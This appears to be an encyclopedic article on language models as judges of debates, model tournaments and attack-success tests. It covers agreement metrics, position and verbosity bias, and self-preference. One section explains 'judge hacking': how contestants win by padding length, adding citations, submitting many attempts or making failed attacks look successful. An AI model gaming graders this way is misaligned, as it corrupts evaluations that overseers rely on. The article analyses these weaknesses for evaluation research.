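# Language models as judges of contests: accuracy, manipulation and comparison with human referees

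## What judging a contest involves and how a judge is measured

A model judge is a language model that names the winner of a contest, scores an entry, or decides whether a claim or an attempt succeeded. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It began as a way to compare chatbots, because human raters were slow and expensive and no simple program could grade an open-ended answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

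Language models have since been used to judge debates, tournaments between models, tests of whether an attack on a model worked, disputed prediction markets and legal disputes. In each of these, a contestant, who may be a person or a model, gains from a particular verdict and often writes most of what the judge reads.

### What the judge receives and returns

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, describes one act of judging as a function with a partly random output. Its inputs are the question, the two entries, a prompt with the instructions, and the settings. The settings are the judging model, the order of the entries, and the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. In a debate, the transcript replaces the entries, and the instructions include the rules, such as what each side had to prove. The instructions normally end with an output format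 so that a program can read the verdict.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) contains two typical prompts for a judge. With the first, the judge scores a response from 0 to 100 based on its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and must reply with only that integer. With the second, the judge decides which of two responses is better and must answer A, B or TIE, with TIE reserved for responses that are "truly indistinguishable".

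The second prompt produces a pairwise verdict, a choice between two entries. This requires no scale, but the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of contestants. Ten contestants make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Judges asked to pick a winner also tend to pick one even when the entries are nearly equal. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers and then score each answer alone. The average gaps in score were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the models still picked winners in the comparisons. This is weak evidence because it covers only 29 pairs and one provider, but *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a consistent result. When one of two equally good answers gained a feature irrelevant to its quality, open-source judges changed their pairwise choice far more often than their scores changed order.

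Scoring one entry at a time (pointwise judging) avoids the forced choice, but Zheng and colleagues warned that scores may miss small differences between entries and may change when a different model does the scoring.

A yes-or-no verdict suits questions such as whether an attack succeeded, an event happened, or an answer is correct. Putting a reference solution in the prompt helps the judge. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could solve the problem when it saw only the question, but got it wrong after reading the answers it had to judge.

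### Truth, human agreement and consistency

A verdict can be judged right by three standards. The first is ground truth, a correct verdict that someone can establish without the judge, such as a checked answer or a recorded game result. The second, used where no ground truth exists, is a human reference verdict, given by one or more people. The third is consistency, which means only that the judge returns the same verdict when it is given the same case again.

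In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges in ways that distinguish these standards. One of their test sets, MT-Bench, contains pairs of chatbot answers and human experts' preferences between them. Another, from *JudgeBench* (2024), contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. JudgeBench is based on the premise that crowd preference is a poor guide to factual and logical correctness on hard questions.

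Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent judge they measured, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it ranked third from the bottom on JudgeBench. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always named the first entry would be perfectly consistent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in models that answer questions rather than judge. On a set of hard science questions, the most consistent frontier model gave highly consistent answers in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

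A judge's agreement with people can also differ from its accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench.

A judge can agree with people more often than other judges do and still give different verdicts when it judges the same case again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench conversations. Qwen 3 32B matched the human verdict most often, at 71.9%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4's stored verdicts, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

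Agreement among several model judges is no substitute for any of this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people rated the comprehensiveness of legal analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance among any number of raters, was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the people. Each model correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the models share a pattern of their own. That is likely, but the people agreed so little that their average score was a very noisy standard, which no judge could have tracked closely.

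The human verdicts used as a standard need checking for the same reason. Haldar and Hockenmaier report 82.7% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but an alpha of only 0.478 after correcting for chance. They also note that the benchmarks they used contain no repeat verdicts from the same person, so the consistency of each human judge can't be measured.

### Accuracy, precision, kappa and MCC

For yes-or-no verdicts every measure starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are entries that succeeded and that the judge passed; false positives (FP) are entries that the judge passed although they failed. True negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN) are the correct and the mistaken rejections. With T for the total:

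- accuracy = (TP + TN) / T
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)]

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through a table of results that could describe a judge of attacks on a model. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed. The judge catches 80 of these and wrongly marks 90 of the 900 failures as successes. Its accuracy is 0.890, but its precision is 0.471, so more than half of its "succeeded" verdicts are false. Its kappa is 0.534 and its MCC is 0.559. Precision is low largely because successes are rare. If half of the attempts had succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.889. Rare successes can also make accuracy misleadingly high. If 1% of attempts succeed, a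 rule that always answers "failed" has an accuracy of 0.990 but detects no successes.

Reports on model judges often give raw agreement instead of kappa. As an example of kappa, suppose that people and a model each judge the same 100 debates.

| | Model names first side | Model names second side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People name first side | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| People name second side | 10 | 10 | 20 |
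| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model and the people agree in 75 + 10 = 85 of the 100 debates, but some of that agreement is expected by chance because both name the first side most of the time. By chance, both would name the first side in 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of debates and the second side in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, for a chance agreement of 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A rule that always named the first side would agree with people in 80 debates but have a kappa of zero. The model is weakest on the debates that people gave to the second side, where it agreed with them only half of the time (second row of the table).

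MCC for the same table is 0.49. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) proves that MCC and kappa always have the same sign and that MCC is always at least as large in absolute value. The gap between raw agreement and kappa also appears in real data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a medical study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa is known to be unreliable when one verdict is very rare, because chance agreement approaches 1 and a handful of disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, several model judges had kappas this low on rare violations despite high raw agreement with people. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa for this reason and reports alternatives, including PABAK, which for two possible verdicts is twice the raw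 agreement minus 1. In the debate example PABAK is 0.70, which is higher than kappa. But the rule that always names the first side would score 0.60, so a judge can score well on PABAK by favouring the first side, which a referee should not do. For contests, the full table is safer than any of these figures alone.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, go further and argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. For yes-or-no judges, they recommend averaging the share of real successes that the judge passes and the share of real failures that it rejects. Neither share depends on how common success is. They accept plain accuracy for pairwise verdicts, where the two labels are balanced. In a contest, the labels are balanced only if the entries are ordered at random. They are unbalanced in a debate format where one side always opens and usually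 wins.

A judge can be consistently too severe and still score well on correlation, another common measure. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with their scores could be 0.95 and its kappa only 0.45. This severity doesn't change the ranking if the same judge marks every contestant, but it hurts contestants who need to reach a fixed pass mark.

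### Position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an entry because of its place in the order. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour the longer entry whatever its content. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models. Zheng and colleagues described all three in 2023 and called the third "self-enhancement bias".

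The order-swap test detects position bias. The judge sees each pair of entries twice, once in each order, with nothing else changed. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs and gives 200 verdicts. In 70 pairs, the same entry wins both times. In 24 pairs, whichever entry comes first wins, and in the other 6, whichever comes second wins. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the swap changes the winner, is 30%. The first position gets 70 + 48 = 118 of the 200 wins, or 59%, while a judge unaffected by position would give it exactly half. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance from that half, here 0.09. Both numbers matter because a judge can be inconsistent without favoring either position overall. If the 30 flipped pairs had split 15 and 15, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the position bias would be zero.

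The test can also be used to correct for the effect of order. Zheng and colleagues award a win only to an entry that wins in both orders and otherwise declare a tie. They mention random ordering as a bolder alternative. This evens out the effect over a long tournament, but it doesn't help a contestant who draws the wrong position in a single final.

Swapping the order of two answers does not show whether a judge favours the longer one. Zheng and colleagues tested for this verbosity bias by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding content. Norman and colleagues instead correlated the difference in length with the verdict and found almost no relation in any of their 21 judges. However, they used chatbots' replies to the 80 MT-Bench questions, and a judge may handle natural variation in length well but still favour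 deliberately padded answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

Self-preference is the hardest of these biases to establish. A model that often votes for its own answers may simply write better ones, so the tester needs ground truth or human verdicts on the same entries for comparison. Zheng and colleagues had human votes but still could not determine from their data whether the models favored their own answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging combined image and text material tended to give their own outputs higher scores.

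### Contestants who adapt, and fairness

In ordinary grading, entries are not tailored to the grader. A judge that favors long answers will make mistakes, but if length is unrelated to who wrote the entry, those mistakes help and hurt everyone about equally and matter less as the number of entries grows. In a contest, each side has a reason to find and exploit this bias. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), model debaters wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words for a GPT-4-Turbo judge, and their ratings rose with the word count. Once one side knows this, the judge's errors favor that side, and further rounds reinforce the wrong result.

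A formula from Collot and colleagues makes the damage easy to calculate. If a judge passes a share TPR of real successes and a share FPR of real failures, then

measured success rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

If a judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, it will report success rates of 17% and 31% for two attackers whose true rates are 10% and 30%. The gap shrinks, but the better attacker still leads. If the weaker attacker then learns to write failed attempts that look like successes, and this raises the FPR on its own entries to 0.3, its measured rate rises to 35%. It now leads, although it succeeds no more often than before. A validation study on neutral material would have found the original error rates but missed the higher FPR on this attacker's entries.

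Submitting many attempts can have a similar effect. If each failed attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, a contestant who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance that at least one is wrongly judged to have succeeded. All these routes count as judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. This can happen through deliberate tactics, selection among many attempts, or training, which can lead a contestant to exploit the errors without anyone looking for them.

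A fair referee treats contestants of equal merit equally. Two equally good entries should have the same chance of winning whatever their position, length or author, and a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts should have the same error rates for every contestant. A coin toss meets this definition, so a fair judge is not necessarily a competent one. A more accurate judge can also be less fair. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct answer in 80.4% of JudgeBench cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in 69.6%, but on MT-Bench Gemini had a position bias of 0.125 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.013.

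The usual summary measures can fail to show that a judge favours one contestant. Suppose that two contestants meet 200 times and each deserves to win 100. One judge makes ten errors in favour of each, so both finish with 100 wins. Another judge makes all 20 errors in favour of the same contestant, who finishes with 120 wins to 80. Both judges have an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.80, and the unfair judge has a slightly higher MCC, at 0.82 against 0.80. The difference appears only when the errors are counted separately for each contestant, which shows that the second judge denied one contestant a fifth of its deserved wins and the other none.

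## Competitive debate speeches scored by models and by people

In competitive debate, teams argue for and against a set topic, called the motion, and judges decide who argued better. These rounds have no ground truth, unlike debates over questions with checkable answers, so researchers compare model judges' verdicts with human ones. The human verdicts come from recruited raters, online audiences or trained tournament adjudicators. How well a model judge appears to perform depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

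### Scores for single speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models as judges of 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a debating system that predates ChatGPT. Expert debaters recorded 152 of the speeches, which the dataset includes as transcripts. The other 479 came from automatic systems, including Project Debater, a version of the early language model GPT-2, and programs that strung together arguments written by people. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The models received nearly the same instructions.

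The first measure tests whether a model could stand in for one of the raters. The researchers took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated their weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count more than small ones. They then replaced each member of the pair in turn with a model and averaged the results. Several models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with people more closely than that.

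The second measure, Kendall's tau, depends only on the order of the speeches. It is based on how often the model and the average human score put the same speech ahead, across every pair of speeches. A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Sternlicht and colleagues added this measure because even their selected pairs of raters had few speeches in common, which made the kappa figures noisy. Tau uses all 631 speeches and all 15 raters.

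Kendall's tau and weighted kappa can rank the same judges differently. Suppose a person gives four speeches 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, model A gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and model B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 5. Model A ranks the speeches in the same order as the person, so its tau is 1, while model B swaps the middle two and has a tau of 0.67. But model A scores every speech one point lower than the person does. If the penalty for a disagreement is proportional to its size, model A has a weighted kappa of only 0.33, compared with 0.60 for model B.

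In the study, Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B because its scores were spread more like the human ones, but it had a lower tau because it ordered the speeches less well. Two small Qwen models also had a higher kappa than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tau is the more useful measure for a contest, since the winner depends on order. Larger models generally had a higher tau, with a marked jump at about 7 billion parameters, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest. Asking for a short justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly, but combining the scores of several strong judges did not help.

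The stronger models also gave lower scores than people did, mainly to machine-generated speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expert debaters' speeches about 4 points on average, as the human raters did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, nearly two points less than the raters. Other strong judges showed the same pattern, and the gap was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches. This fits better than their other suggestion, that averaging 15 raters may have smoothed out extreme human scores, which can't explain the gap because averaging raters doesn't change the mean for a group of speeches. If an expert debater met one of these older systems, a strong model and a human panel would usually pick the same winner, but the model would give a much wider margin.

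### GPT-4.1 against expert debaters

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches of up to 600 words, two for each topic. The best judge from each of five model families scored them, and all five rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher than those of the expert debaters. No human raters checked this result.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would have agreed with these scores. The experts' speeches were transcribed from speech, while GPT-4.1's were written texts with paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. When the researchers sorted the reasons Llama 3.3 70B gave for its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches ranked as the most coherent and clear. Self-preference could have raised the score given by the judge from the GPT-4.1 family, though not those given by Llama or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The earlier agreement with people is also weaker support than it seems, because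 it came from a set in which many speeches were plainly bad. A judge that can tell a GPT-2 speech from an expert's may still be unreliable when both speeches are good.

In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg et al., 2026), Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 six-turn debates, and five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average score. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about equal on most measures of substance, including evidence and convincingness. GPT-4.1 is a later model and may debate better, but if its lead in the earlier study came mainly from presentation, human raters might have found a smaller lead or none.

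### Naming the winner of a round

An opening speech has no earlier arguments to answer, but to judge a whole round, a model must also track which arguments each side rebutted and which it left unanswered, often over more than an hour of speech. The first studies of large language models on this task date from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date.

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short written debates from debate.org. They counted a side as the winner if it led the audience vote by more than two votes. GPT-4 picked the winner in 86.2% of debates and GPT-3.5 in 82.0%. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates and matched the audience in 77.3% and 78.7% of them. These results show that GPT-4 predicted an audience's vote better than two individuals did, which is a narrower finding than the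 paper's conclusion that the models outperform humans.

The models succeeded partly because the side that spoke last usually won. Always choosing that side was right in 67.5% of debates. To test whether a judge relies on this pattern, Liu and colleagues built a set of debates in which the last speaker had won exactly half, since swapping the order of the speeches would put rebuttals before the arguments they answer. GPT-3.5 still chose the last speaker as the winner in 64% of them. It was also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When asked who had lost instead of who had won, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, which is below chance, while GPT-4's fell by less than four percentage points.

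In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried to make longer debates manageable by having a model work through them one speech at a time. The model writes an analysis of the first speech. For each later speech, it receives the new text and its own analyses of the earlier speeches, but not the earlier speeches themselves. It repeats this for separate dimensions: argument, use of sources, language and, in the longest debates, clash (how the teams answer each other). A last step merges these analyses and names a winner.

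The researchers tested Debatrix on PanelBench, a benchmark they built from two collections of debates. The first holds 100 written debates from the website DebateArt, where users vote on the winner and must explain their votes. Liang and colleagues scored a verdict for one side as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a verdict for the other side as 1, then measured the typical distance between the judge and the voters (the root mean square error) on a scale of 0 to 100. Debatrix running on GPT-3.5 had an error of 41.8, compared with 46.6 for GPT-4 and 51.2 for GPT-3.5 when each read the whole debate at once. Debatrix therefore improved on both, but only modestly. Calling every debate a tie would have given an error of 48.2, which is lower than that of GPT-3.5 on its own.

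The second collection has 22 knockout rounds from major university championships in the British Parliamentary format. Two teams speak for the motion and two against, in eight speeches of seven minutes, and each team competes with all three others, including the one on its own side. Two teams advanced in 16 of the rounds, and the benchmark counts either as a correct answer, so a random guess has a 50% chance of being right in those rounds.

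| Way of choosing the winner | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading the whole round | 34.9% |
| Choosing a team at random | 43.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with Debatrix | 51.5% |
| Always choosing Opening Opposition | 72.7% |

Debatrix's lead over random choice is less than two debates out of 22. Nobody could have known in advance that Opening Opposition, the second team to speak, would do so well, but the last row shows that accuracy means little on a set this small and uneven.

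GPT-4's result is easier to explain. It judged each round three times, and in all 66 verdicts it chose one of the two teams that speak in the second half. In 56 of them it chose Closing Opposition, which speaks last and was among the winners in only 6 of the 22 rounds. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last team seems more convincing because it can refute the others without being refuted. Trained adjudicators hear the speeches in the same order and evidently allow for its effect.

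### Model judges against trained adjudicators

*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to real tournament judging. It gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the transcripts of 32 British Parliamentary debates and the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship. The models had to rank the four teams and score all eight speakers in each debate, and the researchers compared the results with the official rankings and scores. All three models misplaced teams by about one position on average, compared with 1.25 for a random ranking.

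The models did no better on speaker scores. They were right only about 70% of the time, even when any score within five points of the official one counted as right. Tiwari and colleagues point out that this tolerance is generous, since the official scores had a standard deviation of just 2.69. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge that ignored the debates and gave every speaker the average score of 80 would be right about 94% of the time.

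Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, came close to running a tournament with a model judge. They staged 200 debates in Chinese among ten human debaters and several AI systems, most of them versions of the researchers' own Agent4Debate. Debatrix, now running on GPT-4o-mini, judged every debate, and so did three people with three to five years of judging experience. Debatrix agreed with the human judges at a rate of 0.56 in all debates and 0.66 in those without human debaters.

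The human judges ranked the human debaters 4th of the ten entrants, while Debatrix ranked them 9th. In 30 debates between people and Agent4Debate, with three points available in each, the human judges gave the people an average of 1.22 points and Debatrix gave them 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute Debatrix's lower scores partly to speech recognition, which left errors and verbal tics in the transcripts, and partly to people rarely citing sources aloud. They suggest that human judges look first at logic and rebuttal.

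Citations were a reliable way to win Debatrix's vote. When the full Agent4Debate faced a version without its search component, the version without search took only 0.21 of 3 points for sources and 0.88 overall. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports something similar. A judge running on Google's Gemini gave an AI debater 17 of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases, and its stated reasons often mentioned the quality and density of the evidence. A contestant who knows this can add citations whether or not they strengthen the case. Models made all the decisions in those 20 rounds, so the 85% win rate doesn't show how the system would fare before trained adjudicators.

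Using several model judges has not ensured reliable verdicts. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of models judged 60 debates between models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of them. No human experts checked the verdicts, so the researchers based their conclusions on other evidence. More recent models agree with each other more, but it is unclear whether their verdicts are better. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found strong agreement among frontier models that judged debates conducted with the help of a search system. Part of the agreement came from judges belonging to the same model family, and accuracy estimates based on the consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

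*Debate Judge Design based on LLM*, by Nakae, Hachisu and colleagues, describes a shortage of trained judges for the English-language debates held by schools and universities around the world, which helps explain the demand for model judges. But the evidence from *DebateBench* and the Chinese debates suggests that the models tested were not ready to replace trained judges. Newer models still need the same comparison with official results.

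### How often human adjudicators agree

Trained judges disagree with each other, which limits how closely a model can be expected to agree with them. In the Chinese debates, the three experienced judges agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting ties as agreement.

To estimate the limit this sets, suppose that every round has a right winner and that each judge independently picks it with the same probability. If each judge is right in 84% of rounds, two judges will agree in 73% of them. A perfect model judge would match any one of them in 84% of rounds and the majority of three in 93%. Debatrix, at 0.56, was well below both limits, so human disagreement alone doesn't explain its low score. But if a later model agreed with individual judges in 85% of rounds, it would have little room to improve by this measure. Real judges probably also make some of the same mistakes, in which case a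 perfect judge would match them less often than this calculation suggests.

One study of three judges is weak evidence on such a general question, and little other evidence exists. *Inter-Judge Agreement*, an analysis of two American speech tournaments held in 1990, already noted how little had been published about agreement between judges.

Agreement can also hide a shared bias. In a thesis on American college policy debate, Trice found that men were 7% more likely than women to win an extra debate, which can decide who advances in a tournament. Trice attributes at least part of the difference to sex rather than talent. About four-fifths of the judges in the debates studied were men. A model judge that reproduced this pattern would agree with the official results more often than one that did not.

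### Whether a debate has a correct winner

The calculation above assumed that each round has a right winner. Whether it does depends on what the judge is supposed to be doing.

On one view, judging a debate means applying rules skillfully. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot*, used in American school debate, tells judges to decide the round "as it is debated, not based on their personal beliefs". Under the association's guidance, *Judging Debate*, judges should give a written reason for the decision that refers to specific arguments made in the debate. On this view, a judge who credits a team with an argument it never made has made a mistake, even if the whole audience would have voted the same way.

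The same round could have different correct winners under different rules. The association's general guidance separates points for individual speakers from the win, so a team can have the better speakers and lose. But under its *World Schools Debate Ballot*, the team with the higher total for content, style and strategy must win.

The other view is that debaters are trying to persuade an audience, and whoever persuades it wins. An audience vote is then the result itself, and a model judge only predicts it. There is some evidence that ordinary raters see winning this way. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their own position before and after each debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that was the model or the human. They may have named that side because it persuaded them, or deciding who won may have changed their minds.

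Debate rules also limit some of what makes a speaker persuasive in open conversation, so the better persuader need not be the better debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than human experts, including world championship debaters. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A seven-minute limit on every speech removes much of that advantage.

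Many competitions combine the two views. Under the world championship manual, trained judges should think as "ordinary intelligent voters" and discount specialist ideas that a speaker hasn't explained. Monash Debaters' *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges* describes emulating a typical educated and intelligent person as a commonly accepted aim in British Parliamentary debate. The Reagan Foundation's *Ronald Reagan Debate Series Ballot* (2025) instructs judges to take the role of the average American voter and lower the scores of debaters who use debating jargon, but also requires them to follow a scoring rubric.

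A debate can arguably have wrong verdicts even if it has no single right one. When an experienced panel splits, either verdict may be a reasonable application of the rules, so a model that sides with the minority has not necessarily erred. If the panel is unanimous, a model that picks the other side has probably made a mistake, and anyone with the transcript can look for it by checking the model's stated reasons against what the speakers said.

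## Tournaments between language models decided by a model judge

Developers often compare language models by having two of them answer the same prompt or debate the same topic while a third picks the winner. A program then turns hundreds or thousands of these verdicts into a ranking. Over that many contests, the judge's random errors largely cancel out, so the ranking is distorted mainly by errors that consistently favour one contestant.

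### From verdicts to a ranking

These rankings usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant one number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded verdicts. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same relationship on a scale where only the gap between two ratings matters. If A wins a share p of its contests against B, then

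rating gap = 400 × log₁₀[p / (1 − p)].

Equal contestants have a gap of zero. A win rate of 70% corresponds to 147 points and one of 90% to 382.

Suppose A deserves to win 70% of its contests against B, and the judge errs at random in 20% of them. A keeps 80% of the wins it deserves and gains 20% of the contests it should have lost, so its recorded win rate is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. The rating gap shrinks from about 147 points to 85. A still leads, but it takes about 63 contests to distinguish a recorded rate of 62% from 50% at the usual 95% level, compared with about 21 for a rate of 70%.

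Suppose that A deserves to win only 45% of its contests against B, and that the judge awards it all of those plus a fifth of the ones it should lose. A's recorded win rate is then 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.56, which puts it 42 Elo points ahead of B when it should be 35 behind. This judge errs in only 11% of contests, little more than half as often as the judge that errs at random, but it reverses the ranking of A and B.

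The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one ranking fits all the verdicts. It returns a single ranking even when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the ranking hides the contradiction. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which made 30 verdicts per question. The researchers counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the verdicts of the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed about 1.1 changes per question. When one model had written all six answers, so that they were closer in quality, Gemini's verdicts needed 4.1 changes and those of Llama 3.1 8B needed 8.9.

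### A debate tournament judged by GPT-4

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) describes an early tournament judged by GPT-4. Nine models debated 25 topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated each topic twice and switched roles for the second debate. A model won the topic only if GPT-4 named it the winner both times.

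The final ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The normalised distance between the two rankings was 0.083, meaning that 3 of the 36 pairs among the nine models were in a different order.

Three student volunteers also judged the 50 debates between two of the contestants, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. They agreed with GPT-4 in 43, 41 and 38 debates, or 122 of 150 verdicts (81%), which is about as often as people agree with each other on MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave the larger model both debates on seven topics and the smaller model both debates on none. On the other 18 topics neither model won twice, so the result seems to have depended mostly on which side a model argued or when it spoke. The volunteers may have agreed with GPT-4 largely about which side was easier to argue rather than which model debated better,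 so their agreement is weaker support for the ranking than it seems.

Moniri and colleagues had the contestants switch roles, which cancels any preference the judge has for one side of the topic or for the last speaker. They argue that this symmetry prevents the judge from biasing the tournament, but the judge could still favor one contestant's style or its own output. GPT-4, which beat all the other contestants, was also the judge.

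When Llama 3 70B judged all of Llama 2 13B's matches again, it named the same overall winner as GPT-4 in every match but one, which gives some reassurance on this point. It gave GPT-4 a 21–0 win over Llama 2 13B, compared with 24–0 when GPT-4 judged the match itself. The exception was the match against Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which Llama 2 13B lost 0–5 with GPT-4 as judge and won 8–4 with Llama 3. Llama 3's decision favoured a model from its own family, although a single match proves little.

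### Agreement with people, between judges and between runs

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 model judges. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, but their kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. Chance agreement, which the researchers give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about a third, which would give Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 84.9% agreement, a kappa of 0.77 rather than the 0.511 they report. The rest of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges do well when people see a clear winner but are much worse at recognising an even contest, and in a tournament they would award undeserved wins.

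It is hard to choose a judge from a league table, because rankings in the same study changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, the largest shift, and eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Part of this is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed by only about 0.006 in kappa, though the gaps on JudgeBench were more than four times as wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top two on all three benchmarks.

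In close contests, the choice of judge can decide the winner. Yagubyan had two small models judge each of 29 pairs 50 times, and even so their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 pairs (76%, kappa 0.51).

Each model also contradicted itself, and on average 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. A majority vote needed an average of 11 trials to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. The 14 easier pairs needed three trials, but 50 were not enough for the other 15. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial, so some of this inconsistency comes from position bias rather than chance.

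This kind of instability rarely changes the overall winner. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models on 50 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of zero. Its verdicts varied on ten of the prompts, but the same model won overall in all ten runs. Noise between runs therefore narrows the gaps between contestants, much like the random judge in the first worked example, and it matters mainly in knockout rounds and very close matches.

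People are inconsistent on this task too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of their questions. When one model had written all the answers, the students' verdict changed with the order of the answers in 33% of pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set. Ten of the 13 models were less consistent than the students. The comparison is unfair to the students, however, because a different student judged each order, so their figure includes disagreement between people, whereas the same model judged both orders.

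### The effect of order and length

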